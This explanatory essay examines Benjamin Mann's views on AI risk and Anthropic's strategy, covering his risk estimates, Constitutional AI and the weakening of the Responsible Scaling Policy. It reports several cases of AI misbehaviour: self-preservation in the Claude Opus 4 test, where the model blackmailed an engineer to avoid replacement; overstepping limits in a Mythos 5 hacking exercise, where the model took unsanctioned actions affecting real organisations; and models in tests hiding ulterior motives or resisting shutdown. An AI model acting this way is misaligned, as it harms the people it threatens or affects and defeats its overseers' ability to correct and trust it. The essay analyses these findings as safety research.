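Mann put the chance of "an X-risk or extremely bad outcome" from AI at between 0 and 10%. X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He called that estimate his best forecast but warned that it wasn't a good one. He said that people who haven't studied forecasting are bad at estimating anything less likely than 10%, and that even trained forecasters find it hard. They normally start from how often similar things have happened, and in this case there is hardly anything similar.

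His whole range lies in the region where he thinks people forecast badly. He considers disaster unlikely, and elsewhere in the interview he called a good outcome overwhelmingly likely, but the range gives little indication of how unlikely he thinks disaster is. One chance in ten and one in ten thousand both fit, and a government would treat those as quite different problems. It would be a mistake to take the midpoint, 5%, as his real estimate. The range also has no end date, and it covers both human extinction and extremely bad outcomes short of extinction. Mann's case for working on the problem requires only a small risk, so he had little reason to narrow the range.

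He has become more hopeful since he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because he now thinks language models understand human values "in a core way". He still thinks the outcome probably depends on how much alignment work people do.

Amodei's estimate is higher than Mann's, which ends at 10%. Huxiu reported that Amodei put the probability of AI causing a collapse of civilisation at 10 to 25%. The estimates may differ partly because Mann described a slightly different event. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling.

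Others are far more worried than Mann. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* featured Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who believes out-of-control AI development could kill everyone. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Kokotajlo, whose forecast date Mann borrowed, put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. That is at least seven times Mann's figure for much the same outcome. The two men roughly agreed in 2025 about when powerful AI would arrive, so most of the difference must come from how likely they think people are to have made it safe by then.

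## His case for a safety-focused company at the frontier

Mann thinks AI will probably go well, but on Lenny's Podcast he still defended working on safety. He also defended doing that work at a company that builds some of the world's most powerful models, which is much harder to justify.

### Why work on an unlikely disaster

In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann argues that the whole future of humanity is at stake, and that alignment work has to come early because it will probably be too late to align superintelligence once it exists. He also considers the problem neglected, and guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked on it, in an industry with capital spending of around $300 billion a year.

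Mann compared the risk to learning that your next flight had a 1% chance of killing you, which would probably make you think twice. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. His range of 0 to 10% also includes a 0.01% chance, which would still mean 800,000 expected deaths. So his argument doesn't require a precise probability, as long as the risk isn't practically zero and extra work can reduce it.

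The comparison is imperfect because a nervous passenger can stay at home. Someone who took the 1% seriously might also conclude that nobody should fly, which by analogy would mean that Anthropic shouldn't build frontier AI. The comparison supports Anthropic's work only if other companies will build superintelligence whatever Anthropic does. The shortage of safety researchers is a reason to hire more of them, but not obviously a reason to start another frontier developer, whose spending on chips adds to the $300 billion.

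### Three scenarios

How much extra work can achieve depends on how hard alignment is. Mann took his view of that difficulty from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. The main remaining dangers are misuse and upheaval from automation, and Anthropic could concentrate on delivering the benefits. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it, so the company would look for safe ways to train powerful models and share those methods with other developers. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would have to prove this and persuade the world to slow down. Mann admitted this would be extremely hard, though he took some encouragement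 from nuclear non-proliferation.

He thinks the middle scenario is the most likely. Anthropic's alignment techniques seemed to be working, which counted against the pessimistic one. But in laboratory tests some models had appeared aligned while pursuing an ulterior motive, so he didn't believe alignment would happen by default either.

His evidence against the pessimistic scenario is weak because, as Anthropic explains, the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose the pessimistic scenario has a 20% chance of being true, and today's techniques would look successful 80% of the time if it were true and 95% of the time if it were false. Seeing them succeed should then lower that chance only to about 17%.

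There is now evidence against the claim itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), although AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The understanding of human values that gives Mann hope therefore did not reliably control what the model did.

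### Why build frontier models

Mann's first reason for being at the frontier is that some safety research doesn't work on weaker models. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues had tried debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that people can spot a bad argument even when they couldn't have found the right answer. The models were too weak, and the team "basically had no results". By 2025, he said, the technique was working, though he didn't describe the results.

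Anthropic adds that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will also need convincing evidence of the danger, which probably has to come from large models.

The blackmail experiment of 2025 is an example of such evidence. Anthropic's testers made Claude Opus 4 an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They designed the scenario to leave Claude little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new model shared its values. Anthropic's later study *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lenny's Newsletter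 lists among the episode's references, found similar behaviour in other developers' models.

Mann complained that news coverage had made it sound as if Claude would blackmail people in real life. He would rather provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory than "let the bad thing happen in the wild", and he said policymakers appreciated the candour. But the follow-up study also weakens his case a little, because if Anthropic could find the problem in its competitors' models, outsiders with access could have found it in Claude. Anthropic answers that research isn't enough, because an organisation also has to know how to get the latest findings into real systems quickly. That is a fair point, since outside testers can't retrain a model to fix the flaws they report.

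Mann also argues that product staff matter because a company without an "economic engine" can't pay for safety work or get governments to listen. He said Anthropic had testified to Congress about the danger of people using AI to create pandemics. Anthropic's trials compared help from a model with help from Google search, and the newer models made a "somewhat significant" difference.

But another strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, a danger Anthropic acknowledged in *Core views*. It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the gap with other public models had narrowed. The restraint didn't last. Mann says that Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, finally put the company at the frontier, and it has tried to stay there. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, objected in his notes on *Core views* that it hardly discusses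 incentives, although the founders, funders and staff would all have enormous incentives to accelerate.

Dario Amodei gave the company's fullest reply in October 2026, in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced the exchange. Calvin had listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business. He said Anthropic's strategy was a "race to the top", in which a company raises industry standards by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier.

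There is some evidence for this. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which tied safeguards to its models' capabilities, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But companies can adopt a framework without slowing down. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

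Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's example has improved its rivals' safety more than its competition has sped up their work. The answer depends largely on how soon those rivals would have reached the same point without Anthropic. The premise that they'll get there anyway is easier to believe now, with several well-funded companies at the frontier, than it was in 2021.

### Constitutional AI and Claude's character

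Mann also argues that safety work improves products. He said Anthropic had expected a tradeoff between the two but found that progress on either helped the other. His main example is Constitutional AI.

Say a user asks for a story. The training process first selects the written Anthropic principles that might apply, such as a rule against hate speech. The model writes a story and checks it against those principles. If the story doesn't comply, the model criticises the draft and rewrites it. Anthropic then throws away the draft and the criticism, and trains the model to go straight from the request to the corrected story.

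The method as Anthropic published it in 2022 has a second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train another model to score answers, and its scores are used in further training. Mann said there were "no humans in the loop", which is a slight overstatement, because people write the principles and the 2022 version still used human ratings to train the model to be helpful.

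Some of the principles came from the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, and Anthropic wrote many of the others. Mann likes the method because the company can decide on values openly instead of leaving them to whichever human raters it happens to hire. He said that a small group in San Francisco shouldn't decide those values alone, and that Anthropic had also asked members of the public what they wanted. Business customers can read the principles and decide whether they trust the model.

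Mann said this research directly shaped Claude's character. People loved the personality of Claude 3 Opus, which he credited to work by Amanda Askell and others on what it means to be helpful, honest and harmless, including how a model can refuse a request without shutting the person down. He connected this work to preventing catastrophe because a safe AI has to understand what people want, which may differ from what they literally say. His example was the wish for everything you touch to turn to gold.

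Awkwardly, a model that understands people better is also more capable. Researchers have long argued over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, was safety research, since it also made the models more valuable. Anthropic insists that it was. RLHF laid the foundation for Constitutional AI, and more honest models can help with alignment research. The company also hoped that profitable safety methods would encourage other developers to invest in safety. These are good reasons to think RLHF was useful, but they don't show that its benefits outweighed the harm of accelerating AI development. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to start the commercial race.

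Customers also pay only for the kinds of safety they notice, and a chatbot's hidden goal is harder for them to notice than its rudeness. Some safeguards annoy them. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed Anthropic's strict biological filters among the things that had cost the company a lot commercially. Mann is right that safety and sales sometimes go together, but they may not in the cases that matter most for a catastrophe.

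Mann also acknowledged that a model can't correct mistakes it can't see. A model left to improve itself might develop secret goals, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown, and he said Anthropic had seen signs of this in laboratory experiments. He hoped that models could learn as scientists do, by testing their ideas against reality. That might make them more capable, but it isn't clear why it would make them share people's aims.

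### The safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic intended its Responsible Scaling Policy to address commercial pressure. Mann explained the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as a scale of danger. ASL-3, where he placed the company's models in July 2025, meant perhaps a little risk of harm. ASL-4 meant significant loss of life if a bad actor misused the model. ASL-5 meant possible extinction, through misuse or because the model pursued aims of its own.

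This was a simplification, because the levels had officially referred to sets of safeguards rather than models since October 2024, and the company had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The important part was Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve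 alone.

The new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections. It also requires a public list of safety goals and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. For highly capable models, the company still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. But it doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Version 3.1, an April update, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

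Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund were more forgiving. The old policy had always had an escape clause in a footnote, at first only for an extreme emergency and later for any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also noted that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Still, they concluded that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

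Mann left OpenAI because he felt that safety wasn't the top priority there when it conflicted with other aims. Anthropic can say that it still puts safety first, because a company that falls behind can't do its safety work, but the same reasoning could excuse almost any decision to keep going.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and is "not a safe AI company". One signatory was Nate Soares, president of MIRI, where Mann once worked. Mann had recommended Soares's book *Replacing Guilt* on the podcast.

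Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, since it announced the change and explained it at length. The breadth of the coalition against Anthropic is less impressive than it looks. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the coalition includes both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. These groups can agree that Anthropic is a bad company and still disagree about whether it should slow down.

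### Pacing the Frontier

By then Mann had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so it asks the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The site lists 1,171 signatories from frontier companies, including Amodei, Krieger and "Benjamin Mann, Co-Founder, Anthropic".

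The letter's signatories ask for the option to pause or slow down later, but they don't ask anyone to do so now, as Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter doesn't specify what the tools should be or how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used them, and it doesn't commit the signatories' employers to anything.

This fits Mann's account of the pessimistic scenario, in which Anthropic would have to get the world to slow down. If that scenario can look like the optimistic one until very late, it makes sense to develop ways to slow down before anyone knows whether they're needed.

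The letter is harder to reconcile with the rest of what he said in 2025. He treated slowing down as something to do if alignment was basically impossible, and he said Anthropic had no evidence that it was. The letter calls for the means to buy time without waiting for such evidence. He had also hoped that a safety-focused company at the frontier could change how AI develops, but the letter describes companies that can't safely slow down even if they want to. Mann could reply that Washington listens to this request because the people making it build frontier models. Until tools for slowing down exist, though, Anthropic's policy allows it to keep going in a close race.
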